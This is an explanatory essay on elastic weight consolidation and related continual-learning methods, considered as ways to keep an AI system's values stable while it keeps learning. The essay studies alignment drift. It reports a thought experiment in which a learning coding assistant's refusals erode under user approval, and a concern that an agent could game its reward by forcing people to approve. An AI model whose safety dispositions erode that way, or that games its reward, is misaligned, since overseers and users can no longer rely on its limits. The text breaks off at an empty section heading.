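# Protecting an AI system's values with elastic weight consolidation and related methods

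## What does it mean to protect an agent's values while it goes on learning?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a neural network on new material while limiting how much it forgets. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2017. The best-known related methods are synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory aware synapses (MAS). All three estimate how much each adjustable number in the network matters to what it learned earlier, and resist changes to that number in proportion. Engineers built them to preserve skills, such as recognising handwritten digits or playing an Atari game. They might also preserve an AI system's values, meaning whatever leads the system to treat some things as worth pursuing and others as off limits.

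### How a network forgets

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, which are roughly comparable to the strengths of synapses in a brain. To train the network, the programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called gradient descent then computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on the current examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This update is calculated only from the current examples, regardless of how much a weight contributes to answers the network learned earlier.

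Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how much damage this can do in a 1989 experiment, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 "one's" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly, and then trained it on the 17 "two's" facts. Within one to five trials of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they were down to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right. People also lose old associations as they learn new ones, but gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic.

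A network forgets earlier tasks because a single set of weights stores everything it learns, not because it lacks room. The same network can learn both tasks when the trainer interleaves them, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. French pictures learning as movement through a space with one dimension for every weight. Training on the one's addition facts brings the network to a point where those sums come out right. Training on the two's facts then moves it to another point, which may be useless for the one's. French also describes "weight cliffs", places where a short move wipes out a great deal of earlier learning. This contradicts a 1986 suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Giving every fact its own weights would prevent this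 interference, but sharing weights is also what lets a network generalise. Early remedies that made the internal representations overlap less did reduce forgetting, but they often made generalisation worse.

A network that fails on old material may still retain some of it. In the early experiments, some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, found something similar in language models trained on a series of text-classification tasks. They retrained only the final layer, which converts the model's internal representation into an answer. This closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together when the original training had included no protection against forgetting. It closed 96–99% of the gap when the training had included replay or distillation,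 two remedies described below. Much of the apparent loss was therefore in how the final layer used the representation. The tasks covered topics, intents and relations between entities, not moral dispositions. If the result extends to those dispositions, a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still contain much of what its refusals depended on.

### Stability and plasticity

The general problem is older than deep learning. French describes it as how to design a system that is sensitive to new input but not radically disrupted by it. Researchers call this sensitivity plasticity and the resistance to disruption stability. A lookup table is perfectly stable but can't generalise, while a standard neural network generalises well but is easily disrupted. Van de Ven and colleagues note that methods that reduce forgetting often make it harder to learn anything new.

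Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off between stability and plasticity. They defined stability as how well a model's internal representation still separated the categories of old tasks after later training, and plasticity as how much training on a new task improved the separation of that task's categories. They repeated the analysis with ten models, five clustering algorithms and three scores. The correlation between stability and plasticity was negative in all 150 combinations, with a mean of −0.74. The combinations overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 150 independent confirmations, and the pattern nearly disappears (mean −0.13, with mixed signs) when the analysis uses the answers from the trained final layer instead. Within the representation, though, the trade-off looks real, so we should expect a method that protects values to make the model somewhat worse at learning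 new tasks.

### Why it matters more for a system that never stops learning

Most language models in use are at risk of forgetting only when their developer trains them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the weights are frozen, conversations with users can't overwrite anything in them. The developer updates the model in discrete batches and can test each update before release. If an update does too much damage, the developer can retrain the whole network on old and new data together, which van de Ven and colleagues say companies tend to do anyway, despite the cost.

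A system that learns while it works loses these protections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Sometimes it refuses a request, and the user objects that they are a security professional who needs the code for a legitimate test. Many such users are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot becomes slightly less likely to refuse each time, and much less likely over thousands of conversations, even though nobody has attacked it. CodeBot is a thought experiment, but its central premise is sound. Safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes, with no barrier around it.

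The order of training matters too. Developers have so far been able to apply safety training near the end, so little comes afterwards to undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning during deployment eliminates it. The essay also distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can carry an agent arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators examined. Even tiny updates can add up to a large change if nothing limits their total. Continual learning also makes testing harder, because many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model, as Stephanie Chan observes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

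### A value function that keeps learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes an agent whose values change throughout its life. Byrnes studies "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn by the same principles as the human brain. In Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal which actions to repeat. The reward function is innate. It treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and it includes various social drives. Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and holds that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes from it directly or indirectly. Neuroscientists disagree about parts of this account, particularly how much of the cortex learns from scratch.

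*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning algorithms that run all the time on top of the innate rewards. One improves a model of the world and finds plans, and the other updates desires. For example, hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's world model but not their desires, while trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives them a new desire.

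In an artificial agent, desires of this kind correspond to a value function, or critic, which *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* defines as the learned expected sum of future rewards. A common way to train one is temporal-difference learning. Write V(s) for the current estimate of how much reward will follow from situation s. The agent acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. The error in its estimate is

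δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. The algorithm then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way towards the better-informed figure. If the estimate was 5, the reward and what follows it come to 8, and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.3. In a neural network the change happens through the weights, so it can also shift the estimates for situations the agent has not visited in months.

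An agent's values can therefore change in two ways. In interference, the agent learns something unrelated, and the new learning alters shared weights that an old valuation depends on, as happened with the one's sums. In revision, the value-learning algorithm works as intended and brings the value function closer to the rewards. Research on forgetting developed around the problem of interference, but Byrnes worries about revision. Any reward function that people write will contain errors, and an agent whose value function fits it ever more closely will come to exploit them. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, an agent may learn that forcing people to approve also earns reward.

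In response, Byrnes considers stopping some updates to an agent's desires while letting its world model keep learning, since an agent needs to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He has in mind limits on particular kinds of update in particular situations, because he thinks setting the learning rate for all desires to zero at a fixed date would be too crude. Human compassion may work a little like this. Byrnes hypothesizes that a detector for other people, somewhere in the brain, learns only when someone is physically present and keeps operating, without learning, when nobody is. That would explain why most people do not gradually learn to cheat absent friends, though he says the hypothesis is simplified.

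Protection aims to let an agent's knowledge and skill change quickly while its values change slowly. After any period of new learning, the agent should do new tasks about as well as an unprotected agent would, and its judgements of what is good or permitted in a reference set of situations should have changed very little. The values should still be able to change, because they may be wrong to begin with. The agent's behaviour can also change while its values stay the same. For example, an agent that learns a medicine is toxic should stop recommending it.

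However, knowledge, skill and value are hard to separate fully. A chess player's sense that a position is promising is both a valuation and a large part of the player's skill. Byrnes concedes that limiting changes to an agent's desires may make it less capable, and that the size of the loss depends on how much of the agent's work relies on foresight and how much on learned habit. He suggests letting new desires form where the agent needs them but keeping them too weak to outweigh the ones that matter for safety.

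### Three things that go by the name of values

Research on this subject uses "value" for at least three things. In reinforcement learning, it means the output of the value function, a number that predicts the reward for each situation or action. An engineer can read that number directly and compare it with last month's, but in most experiments the reward is a game score. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* reports that an agent learning Atari games one after another quickly forgot each game once it stopped playing it, and forgot less with EWC. This result is about skill at the games and is not evidence about moral commitments.

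A language model's values are dispositions it acquired from safety training, such as refusing to help with a crime. They aren't stored in a separate module or recorded as a number, so researchers infer them from behaviour, often from the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with. Behaviour is an imperfect guide because an agent can have a desire without acting on it. Byrnes gives the example of his own wish to visit Paris, which exists in his brain although he has not yet gone. He argues that the line between desire and behaviour would be clear in a brain-like agent but is fuzzy and disputed in language models trained on human feedback.

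Animals learn from experience to expect reward or harm from places, cues and actions, and they may also lose these learned valuations abruptly. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Relearning the 40-second delay took them as long as switching to 8 seconds had, which suggests that the 8-second training had erased what they first learned. Rats that learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them. This closely parallels interleaved training in a network, although the rats forgot when the reward would come, not their liking for it.

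Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. In all three, learning changes connections that also serve other purposes, so all three risk interference. But they differ in what drives the learning, whether the valuation has a separate location, and how anyone would notice that it had changed. Byrnes regards language models and reinforcement-learning agents as "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other. The warning is about whether such systems follow instructions sensibly, but it applies at least as well to forgetting. A method's origin in neuroscience isn't evidence that it works in artificial networks either. The way the brain stabilises synapses inspired DeepMind's EWC, but the method could work or fail in networks whether or not brains do anything similar.

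### The families of remedy

The most relevant remedies fall into three families. The first penalises changes to the weights. It stores each weight's earlier value as an anchor and adds a term to the loss that grows as the weight moves away from it. EWC, SI and MAS belong to this family, and because they scale the penalty to each weight's estimated importance, they are called importance-weighted consolidation below. The second, replay, mixes stored or generated examples of old material into the new training, so that gradient descent reduces the loss on both. It works at scale. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports more stable learning without forgetting in further training of Llama-family language models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) per language. The third, distillation, trains the network to reproduce the outputs of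 another network, here a saved copy of its earlier self. This preserves the outputs while leaving the weights free to change.

Replay and distillation constrain what the network does on inputs the trainer supplies, so to protect values, those inputs would have to represent every situation in which the values matter. A penalty on changing important weights needs no old examples once someone has measured each weight's importance, and it affects everything those weights contribute to, including responses nobody thought to test. This makes it attractive for protecting values, but it relies on the large assumption that keeping the right weights from changing will also keep the values from changing.

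Any such method has to beat two crude baselines, which are freezing some or all of the weights (setting their learning rate to zero) and lowering the learning rate for every weight. Freezing all the weights preserves the old learning but prevents any new learning, and freezing only some requires knowing which ones to choose. A uniformly low learning rate slows every weight alike, whether or not the old material depends on it. Gradient descent still moves the weights in the same direction, so halving the rate roughly doubles both the time it takes to lose the one's sums and the time it takes to learn the two's. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections in their own networks, and neither reduced the forgetting satisfactorily.

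## How do the methods decide which weights to hold in place?

To beat those baselines, a method has to measure how much the old learning depends on each weight. EWC derives this measure from probability theory, SI from a running record of training, and MAS from how strongly the network's output responds to each weight. The three methods rely on quite different reasoning but measure nearly the same thing.

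### Deriving EWC

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), the DeepMind paper that introduced EWC, starts from the observation that many settings of a network's weights perform equally well. A large network has a region of good settings for the old task, and some point in or near that region is probably good for the new task too. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, Aich (2021) draws the good regions for two tasks as overlapping ellipses and describes learning without forgetting as a search for the overlap. This assumes an overlap exists. If new training rewards the same responses that old training discouraged, as in the CodeBot thought experiment, no setting satisfies both, and a penalty can only determine the compromise between them.

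To find the overlap without the old data, the trainer needs a summary of which settings the old data favoured. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, provides one. Write θ for the list of all the weights, A for the old data and B for the new. Instead of a single best θ, a Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible θ. Statisticians call this distribution the prior before the learner sees some data and the posterior afterwards. If A and B are independent of each other once θ is known, then

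log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A).

The left side is the plausibility of θ given all the data. On the right, log p(B | θ) measures how well θ explains the new data, and in ordinary training it is the negative of the loss on that data. The next term, log p(θ | A), is the posterior after the old data, which serves as the prior for the new. The last term does not contain θ, so it doesn't affect which θ is best. All the old data's information about the weights is in log p(θ | A). A learner that kept p(θ | A) exactly could throw the old data away and forget nothing, and the order of the tasks would not matter.

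For a network with millions of weights, nobody can compute that distribution, so EWC approximates it in three steps. The first is Laplace's method. Training on A ended at some setting θ*, where −log p(θ | A) has a local minimum. The slope there is zero, so near θ* the function looks like a bowl:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the bowl curves. A distribution whose logarithm is an upside-down bowl is a Gaussian, or bell curve. This one peaks at θ*. It is narrow in directions where the old loss curves sharply, because the old data tightly constrain the weights there, and wide where the loss is nearly flat.

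The second step replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which is easier to compute. For a single weight it is

F_i = the average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²,

where x ranges over old inputs and y over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. In practice, the programmer feeds in an old input, samples an answer with the probabilities the network assigns, computes how fast the log-probability of that answer changes with each weight, squares the result and averages over many inputs. A weight has a high F if a small change to it would noticeably change the network's predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues list three reasons for using F: it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it needs only first derivatives, and it is never negative, so the penalty can never reward a weight for moving away.

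For example, if a classifier has one weight, θ, and answers "yes" to an input x with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), the formula gives F = x²p(1 − p). An input of x = 2 contributes 1 when the classifier is undecided (p = 0.5), but only 0.04 when p reaches 0.99. The weight therefore loses importance on well-learned examples, a problem that *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) tries to correct. Programmers also often compute F from the correct labels instead of sampled answers, and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that the resulting versions of the Fisher information are not interchangeable.

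The third step keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number per weight. The full matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, most of them describing pairs of weights. Dropping the off-diagonal entries discards information about how changes to two weights can cancel or compound each other.

What remains is the EWC loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

L_new is the loss on the new task, and the sum runs over all the weights. θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its anchor and F_i is its importance. The penalty strength, λ, sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its anchor and is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. F and θ* stay constant during training on the new task, so the method stores only two extra numbers per weight.

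In theory, the derivation fixes λ. Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) shows that when the network predicts the old data almost perfectly, the Hessian is about N_A times the Fisher information, where N_A is the number of old examples. λ should therefore equal N_A if L_new is a total over the new examples, or N_A/N_B if it is an average over N_B of them. The approximations are too rough for this to work reliably, so practitioners search for a good value instead. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari games. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), 25 worked best out of five values from 12 to 175. These values depend on the scale of the loss, so they are of little use in other experiments. The search also requires a measure of how much old learning has survived. For a language model's values, that measure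 is indirect, such as the attack success rate.

Earlier methods also used a quadratic penalty. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, French and Chater's 2002 method had to recompute the curvature for every sample, and a 2013 method called ELLA had to invert a matrix with a row for every weight. The computation EWC needs grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples, which made it practical for deep networks. To test whether F tracks importance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. The agent played better when most of the noise fell on weights with low F than when it fell evenly on all of them, although noise confined to directions with an estimated importance of zero also hurt its play.

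### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on the old task, with F = 10 for the first and F = 0.1 for the second. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 3)², which is lowest when both weights are 3. Let λ = 1, and suppose the quadratic approximation is exact, so the penalty equals the rise in the old loss.

Each weight settles where the pull of the new task balances the pull of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ_i − 3) + F_i(θ_i − 1) = 0, so θ_i = (3 + F_i)/(1 + F_i). The first weight, with F_1 = 10, settles at 13/11, or about 1.18. The second, with F_2 = 0.1, settles at 3.1/1.1, or about 2.82. The alternatives are to use no penalty or to give both weights the same F_i of 5.05, the average of 10 and 0.1.

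| Method | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.00 | 3.00 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty of 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| EWC | 1.18 | 2.82 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks. It lets the second weight move ten times as far as the first, and each movement raises the old loss by about 0.165. Tuning the uniform penalty would not close the gap. Any method that moves both weights equally, such as a weaker uniform penalty or a low learning rate with early stopping, has to move each weight by 0.71 to bring the new loss down to 1.67. That raises the old loss by 2.53, nearly eight times as much as EWC does. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network that learned to classify images of digits with shuffled pixels. With a uniform penalty, the network kept much of its performance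 on the first task but could not learn the second properly.

EWC's advantage over the uniform penalty depends on the weights differing in importance. If both weights had F = 5.05, the two penalties would be identical. The advantage also depends on the new task being able to use weights that the old task does not need. If only the first weight could reduce the new loss, EWC would protect the old task mainly by preventing the network from learning the new one.

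### A limit on movement, not a ban

The pull of the spring on weight i is λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), which grows with distance. Suppose new training pushes the weight with a constant force g, meaning that every unit of movement lowers the new loss by g however far the weight has already gone. The weight stops where the two forces balance:

θ_i − θ*_i = g/(λF_i).

With λ = 1, a push of 2 moves the first weight in the example by 0.2 and the second by 20. A low learning rate only delays the damage, whereas EWC limits how far each weight moves in total, as long as the anchor stays fixed.

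However, no finite importance makes a weight immovable. A push twice as strong moves the weight twice as far, so if later training pushes hard and consistently on a weight that a value depends on, that weight will move.

Most of the harm from a constant push may even come through weights with low importance. In the example, moving the first weight by 0.2 raises the old loss by 0.2, while moving the second by 20 raises it by 20. Importance is measured only near a weight's starting value, so the true damage from such a large movement could be much smaller or much larger than 20.

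Raising λ helps only until training becomes unstable. At each step of ordinary gradient descent, the penalty multiplies the weight's displacement from its old value by 1 − ηλF_i, where η is the learning rate. If ηλF_i exceeds 2, the weight overshoots its old value by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.001, this happens once λF_i passes 2,000. Freezing a weight is a better way to keep it exactly where it is.

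### Third and later tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a separate penalty for each old task. When a network that has learned task A and then task B moves on to task C, one penalty pulls it towards the weights it had after A and another towards the weights it had after B. Huszár showed that this counts A twice, because the penalty for A already applied while the network learned B, so the weights it reached after B reflect both tasks.

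Suppose, for example, that the best value for a single weight is 0 for task A, 3 for task B and 6 for task C, with the same curvature for each. The best value for all three together is the average, 3. After training on A, the weight is at 0. Training on B with a spring anchored at 0 moves it to 1.5. If training on C then uses one spring anchored at 0 and another at 1.5, the weight ends at (0 + 1.5 + 6)/3 = 2.5. In that result, A counts for a half, C for a third and B for only a sixth.

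Huszár applied Laplace's method again after B, which gives a single penalty anchored at the latest weights, with the importances added together:

½ Σ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(θ_i − θ*_B,i)².

In the example, this is one spring of double stiffness anchored at 1.5. The weight ends at (2 × 1.5 + 6)/3 = 3, which is the right answer. The correction also saves memory, because the trainer keeps only one anchor and one running total of importance, regardless of the number of tasks. Huszár adds that experimenters might never notice the original bias, since a search over λ can compensate by giving later tasks more weight.

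Huszár's note contains no experiments, and in a real network the bowl around each solution is only approximately quadratic. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) point out that F should be remeasured for every old task whenever the anchor moves, which would require the old data. They also expect the network to remember the oldest tasks less well once nothing ties it to the weights it had when it learned them, so a moving anchor may allow slow drift. Huszár describes another version that keeps a separate penalty for each dataset and corrects the centres to avoid the double counting. It needs more storage, but the trainer can drop one dataset's penalty and retrain on that dataset while the others stay protected. This would suit an engineer who wanted to revise one value and leave the rest alone.

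Adding importances together creates a different problem, because the penalty for changing a weight never shrinks. If every task has a different best value for the same weight but the same curvature, the second task moves the weight half of the way to its best value, and the fiftieth moves it only a fiftieth of the way. *NORACL* (2026) derives this kind of decline for a simple network of fixed size, where the share of each new task that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

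Schwarz and colleagues address this with online EWC, in which the old total shrinks before each addition:

F*_new = γF*_old + F_latest,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. The next task's penalty uses γF*_new as its stiffness, anchored at the latest weights. In one of their experiments, a network learned 50 handwritten alphabets in turn with γ = 0.95. By the time it reached the last alphabet, the importance measured on the first had shrunk to 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8% of its original size. The total can't grow indefinitely either. In the example with equal curvatures, each new task would always be able to move the weight at least 5% of the way. Storage was also far smaller, at 446,000 numbers for online EWC against 11.1 million for the original method.

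Schwarz and colleagues call the result graceful forgetting. It is a reasonable tradeoff for skills but could be a serious flaw for values. If value training came first, its protection would fade as fast as the protection for any obsolete skill, halving about every 14 tasks at γ = 0.95. To keep the values protected, a designer would have to exempt value training's part of the total from the decay or repeat the value training from time to time.

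Online EWC also rescales each task's Fisher information to a standard size before adding it. Without this step, a task on which the agent acts almost deterministically would get more protection than one on which it often varies its actions, because small changes to the weights disturb near-certain predictions more. The method requires a signal when a task ends, but not the task's identity. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* removes the need for that signal by measuring the Fisher information every 10,000 steps.

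### Synaptic intelligence

EWC estimates each weight's importance once, after training on a task has finished. SI, introduced by Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, tracks how much each weight contributes to the fall in loss during training.

Let g_k be the gradient of the loss with respect to weight k. If a training step changes each weight by a small amount δ_k, the loss changes by approximately Σ g_k δ_k, which is a sum with one term per weight. Adding up the steps from the start of training to the end gives a path integral,

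L(end) − L(start) = Σ_k ∫ g_k(t) θ′_k(t) dt,

where θ′_k(t) is the speed at which weight k is moving at time t. The total depends only on where the path begins and ends, but it splits exactly into contributions from the individual weights. Zenke and colleagues define the contribution of weight k as

ω_k = −∫ g_k(t) θ′_k(t) dt,

with the minus sign so that a weight that helped to lower the loss gets a positive score. Together, the scores add up to the whole fall in loss.

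These scores can't serve directly as stiffnesses, because a weight can earn a high one just by travelling a long way. Return to the two weights with F = 10 and F = 0.1, and suppose that the first began 1 unit from its final value and the second began 10 units away. The first lowered the old loss by ½ × 10 × 1² = 5, and the second by ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5. Their scores are equal, although moving the first would do a hundred times as much damage. SI therefore divides by the square of the distance moved:

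Ω_k = Σ ω_k / (Δ_k² + ξ),

where Δ_k is the net distance weight k moved during a task, the sum runs over past tasks, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a weight has barely moved. The two weights now get 5 and 0.05, which is half of F in each case. The new training then minimises

L_new + c Σ Ω_k (θ_k − θ*_k)²,

where c plays the part of λ. With c = 1 and negligible ξ, this is exactly the EWC penalty from the example. The division has a geometric meaning as well. It picks out the one parabola that has its lowest point at the anchor and falls by ω_k over the distance Δ_k, so the penalty stands in for the old loss as that weight experienced it.

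The scores (Ω) match the curvature of the old loss exactly only when that loss is quadratic and the weights don't interact. Zenke and colleagues find that if the weights of a quadratic loss do interact, the scores match the curvature on average over random starting points. For more general losses, the curvature changes during training, and they expect no simple relation between Ω and the curvature at the end.

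SI is local because it calculates each weight's importance from only that weight's gradient and movement, which gradient descent computes anyway. It is online because it adds the product of the two to a running total at every step. EWC needs an extra pass through the old data when a task ends, and computing its F exactly means summing over every answer the network could give. SI still depends on a signal that a task has ended, because that is when it adds to Ω, resets ω and moves the anchor.

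A more serious drawback for protecting values is that SI has to run while the network learns whatever SI is meant to protect, so nobody can apply it afterwards to a finished model whose training went unrecorded. Even if SI runs during safety training, it may underestimate the importance of weights that the training relied on but hardly changed. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) raise this objection in *Memory Aware Synapses* about networks that start from an already trained model, as they do in most safety training.

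### Memory aware synapses

MAS dispenses with the loss. Aljundi and colleagues reasoned that what a trainer wants to preserve is the network's output, so the importance of a weight should be the amount by which the output changes when the weight does. Their formula is

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_k |∂‖f(x_k; θ)‖² / ∂θ_i|,

where f(x_k; θ) is the list of numbers the network produces for input x_k, ‖f‖² is the sum of their squares, and N is the number of inputs. The penalty has the same form as before, λ Σ Ω_i(θ_i − θ*_i)².

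The sum of squares is a shortcut that takes a single backward pass through the network, whereas measuring the sensitivity of every output separately would take one pass per output. However, it can miss some changes. Suppose a network scores "comply" at 3 and "refuse" at 4. A weight that raises the first score by 4 units for every 3 by which it lowers the second leaves the sum of squares unchanged for small movements, so MAS rates it as unimportant on that input, even though changing it could turn a refusal into compliance. Averaging over many inputs makes it less likely that MAS will miss such a weight, but doesn't rule it out.

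Since its formula doesn't use correct answers, MAS can measure importance on unlabelled data, including data the system processes after its release. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, which stays in one position, so the system doesn't need to remember how things look from elsewhere. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2019) extends MAS to a stream of data that isn't divided into tasks, using rules for when to update the importances and which data to use.

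Aljundi and colleagues want the network to keep what it uses often and be free to forget the rest. This suits a camera, but an agent may need some of its values only rarely. Suppose a coding assistant gets one dangerous request in a million. If an engineer measured importance on its everyday traffic, that request would have almost no effect on which weights are held in place. The engineer could correct this by choosing the inputs deliberately, and would not need to write a model answer for each one.

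MAS also has a version that treats each layer separately. In a common type of network, this version makes a connection's importance proportional to the average product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. This resembles Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

### Why the three methods agree

In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), Frederik Benzing found that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, and that SI works mainly for a reason its inventors did not intend.

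SI overestimates the path integral because of noise in the gradients. Calculating the true gradient g would require the whole training set at every step, so the program uses a small random sample, a minibatch, whose gradient is g + σ, where σ is noise. SI multiplies this gradient by the weight's movement, which contains the same noise because it was computed from the same minibatch. With a learning rate of 1, and ignoring signs, SI records (g + σ)², while the correct product is g(g + σ). The noise in the correct product averages to zero, leaving g², but squared noise is positive and doesn't cancel, so SI records g² + σ² on average. If g is 0.1 and σ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, SI records 1.01 on average instead of 0.01. In Benzing's experiments, the part of the total that came from this bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part.

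Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflated their scores and compensated with a smaller c, but Benzing realised that the inflation was useful. If individual predictions depend heavily on a weight, its gradient varies greatly from one minibatch to the next. The average squared gradient is close to what the Fisher information measures. Zenke and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the square root of v, a running average of its squared gradients. The recorded total is then roughly proportional to v/√v, which is √v, and so roughly to the square root of the Fisher information.

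Benzing tested this by separating the two parts. An unbiased version of SI took the gradient from one minibatch and the movement from another, so their noise was independent. A bias-only version used the difference between the ordinary and unbiased estimates, which is the movement multiplied only by noise. If the path integral explained SI's success, the bias-only version should have failed. Benzing compared the versions on Permuted MNIST, which has ten tasks of recognising digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each, and Split CIFAR, which has six tasks of sorting photographs into ten classes. The figures are average accuracies over all the tasks.

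| Measure of importance | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias alone matched SI on the digits and slightly beat it on the photographs. Removing the bias lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The unbiased version still did fairly well, so the path integral has some use by itself, but it seems to add nothing to what the noise already provides.

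Benzing's explanation also implies that larger minibatches should weaken SI, because they contain less noise. With 2,048 examples per minibatch instead of 256, SI's accuracy fell to 96.2% on the digits and 70.0% on the photographs. A replacement that Benzing designed to estimate √v directly, even with large minibatches, scored 97.1% and 74.4%. Developers usually train language models on large batches, so a direct estimate would probably protect such a model better than SI.

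MAS also roughly tracks the square root of the Fisher information, but for a different reason. When a network is confident, its most likely answer dominates the MAS formula. The result is roughly the average absolute size of the gradient of that answer's log-probability. EWC uses the Fisher information, which averages the square of the gradient. If a weight's gradients follow a bell curve around zero, their average absolute size is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. Benzing found a correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher information of around 0.9 on the digits and close to 1 on the photographs.

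Nobody has a good theoretical reason to prefer the square root in this setting. It narrows the differences between weights, so the two weights in the example, with importances of 10 and 0.1, would get stiffnesses of about 3.16 and 0.32. They would then settle at 1.48 and 2.52, with the old loss up by 1.27 and a new loss of 1.27. That total is higher than EWC's and lower than the uniform penalty's, but the example assumes a perfectly quadratic loss, which favours EWC. In Benzing's tests the choice made almost no difference. An engineer trying to protect values should therefore focus more on which inputs to use for measuring importance than on which of the three formulas to use. All three rate a weight by how much the network's predictions on those inputs depend on it, whether or not the predictions express moral judgements.

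## Where do the importance estimates go wrong?

Importance scores are estimates, but they rank weights usefully. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of Atari agents, they found that an agent performed better if the noise fell mostly on weights with low Fisher information.

Noise confined to weights that EWC rated completely irrelevant did as much harm as noise spread in inverse proportion to importance, though it should have done none. The test covered ten full games of Breakout, with fresh noise at every time step. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC is over-confident that certain weights don't matter. They thought this might explain why their agent scored lower on ten different games than ten separate networks would have.

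The noise may have carried the weights beyond the region where EWC's quadratic approximation holds, or the sample of game situations may have left out some in which those weights matter. Both explanations are more likely than interactions between weights, which the diagonal of the Fisher matrix leaves out. This test was poorly suited to detecting such interactions. When the noise on each weight is independent, the interaction terms are positive as often as negative and average to zero, so the expected damage within the quadratic approximation depends only on the diagonal.

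### Weights that matter together

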